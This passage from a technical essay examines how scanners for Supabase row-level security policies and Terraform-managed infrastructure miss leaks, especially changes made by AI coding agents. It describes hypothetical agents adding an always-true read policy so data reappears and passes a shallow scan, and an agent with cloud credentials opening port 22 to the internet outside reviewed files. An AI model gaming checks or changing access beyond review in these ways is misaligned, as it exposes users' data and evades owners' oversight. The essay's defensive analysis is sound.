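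Supabase may well have warned Moltbook. Supabase (2026) wrote on 7 January, about three weeks before Wiz's discovery, that it emails project owners when they create tables without row-level security. Neither Wiz nor Nolan reports whether the founder saw such an email. An alert about a live table also arrives after the exposure has begun, and the owner still has to restrict access to the table.

Safer defaults help more. Supabase turns on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard, but a model usually creates tables by running SQL, which bypasses that default. Owners can add a trigger that turns it on for every new table, including those created by SQL. If the model then doesn't write an access policy, the app shows no data, and someone will notice. But the quickest way for the model to make the data reappear is to add a policy that lets everyone read everything, and a scan that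 only checks whether a policy exists would pass it.

### One policy on two tables

Suppose that an online shop has a table of products and a table of private messages between buyers and sellers. Row-level security is on for both, and a model has written the same policy for each:

```
create policy "everyone reads" on products
  for select using (true);

create policy "everyone reads" on messages
  for select using (true);
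```

The expression `true` holds for every row, so anyone can read both tables. The products should be public because strangers have to see them before buying, but exposing the messages is the same leak as Moltbook's.

Supabase's rule would warn about both tables, and its documentation lists product catalogues as a possible false positive. Neon's rule deliberately leaves out read-only policies, because they are a common way to publish data, so it would report neither table. On these two tables, Supabase's rule has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, while Neon's has a recall of zero. As with public buckets, the right verdict depends on what the owner means to publish, so these errors don't mean that either rule is badly written.

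Policies that let everyone read a table are also too common to forbid. PostgreSQL's documentation has an example in which all users can read a table of users but each can change only their own row. One of Supabase's suggested fixes for a different finding includes a policy that makes profiles "viewable by everyone", which Supabase's rule against always-true policies would flag.

Policies for write access are easier to judge than those for read access, since few apps want strangers to change other people's data. Everyone was meant to be able to read Moltbook's posts, for example, but not to edit them. React Doctor's *supabase-rls-policy-risk*, a rule for SQL files, therefore focuses on policies that let everyone write.

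Column names can help a scanner find gaps in policies. The tool pgrls looks for tables that have an `owner_id` column but no policy that uses it. In its example, employees cannot see another company's documents but can read all of their colleagues' drafts. The tool reports this at its "info" level and leaves the decision to the developer. This is sensible because a shop's products might also have an `owner_id` for the seller and still be public.

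### A policy that mentions the right columns

A policy can use all the relevant columns and still admit the wrong people. Supabase's documentation for its rule on multiple policies contains an example, apparently by accident. A company wants employees to see the records of people in their own department who are below their own grade. It has one policy for the department and one for the grade. PostgreSQL normally allows access if either policy does, so the two together allow too much. The documentation recommends combining them:

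```
using (
  department = current_user_department()
  or grade_level >= current_user_grade_level()
)
```

This still joins the conditions with "or", and it has also reversed the comparison of grades. An employee can now read the records of everyone in the department and of everyone at the same or a higher grade anywhere in the company. The stated purpose needs a different expression:

```
using (
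  department = current_user_department()
  and grade_level < current_user_grade_level()
)
```

The version recommended in the documentation clears the finding because only one policy remains, and a rule against always-true expressions would pass it too. However, it doesn't fix the underlying problem, and a coding agent that followed the documentation would copy it.

### Changes that bypass the files

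A team can extend scanning to SQL if it keeps its database changes in files. React Doctor's *supabase-table-missing-rls* describes a rule that requires the file that creates a table to also enable row-level security on it. But according to Supabase, some developers turn row-level security off while building a prototype. If they do that in the dashboard, the file still contains the line that enables it, and the scan still passes.

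The same thing happens with the infrastructure that Terraform manages. An agent that is trying to fix a failed connection, and has credentials for the cloud account, could run this command:

```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
  --group-id sg-0a1b2c3d --protocol tcp \
  --port 22 --cidr 0.0.0.0/0
```

The command opens port 22 to the internet without changing any file, so Checkov's rule for that port still passes. Somebody who then runs `terraform plan` may see the difference, but only if Terraform manages that security group's rules. The plan would not show a group that the agent itself created.

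Supabase's dashboard assistant can now write a policy from a plain-language description and apply it directly to the database, and coding agents can fetch the advisors' findings through their own connection. This makes repairs quicker, but it also lets a model change who can read a table without producing a file for a scanner or a colleague to review.

A control that runs in the system receiving the change avoids this gap, as account-wide blocks do for buckets and admission control does for Kubernetes. Supabase's trigger for new tables is one such control, although it would not stop somebody from switching row-level security off later. Running the advisors on a schedule would catch that, after some delay. A team can also withhold the database credentials from the agent, so that it has to propose changes as SQL files for the deployment pipeline to apply.

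### Querying the database as a stranger

Palmer's script suggests another check, which a team could run on its own app before launch. It sends the queries that a visitor could send and compares the answers with what the owner expects. For the shop, the expectations fit in a small table:

| Who asks for every row | products | messages |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor without a login | all | none |
| Alice | all | only those she sent or received |

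The test results do not depend on how the policies were written or which tool made the last change. The test in the first row would catch the always-true policy on messages, and a similar test for Linkable would have caught the fault that appeared only when the user was not logged in. Supabase's guide includes a command for running database tests, `supabase test db`, in its steps for securing a table.

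Each test covers only the users and database tables it includes, and someone has to supply the expected answers. If the model that wrote the policies also fills in the table of expected answers, it may repeat the same mistake, but a shop owner can check these four cells without knowing SQL.
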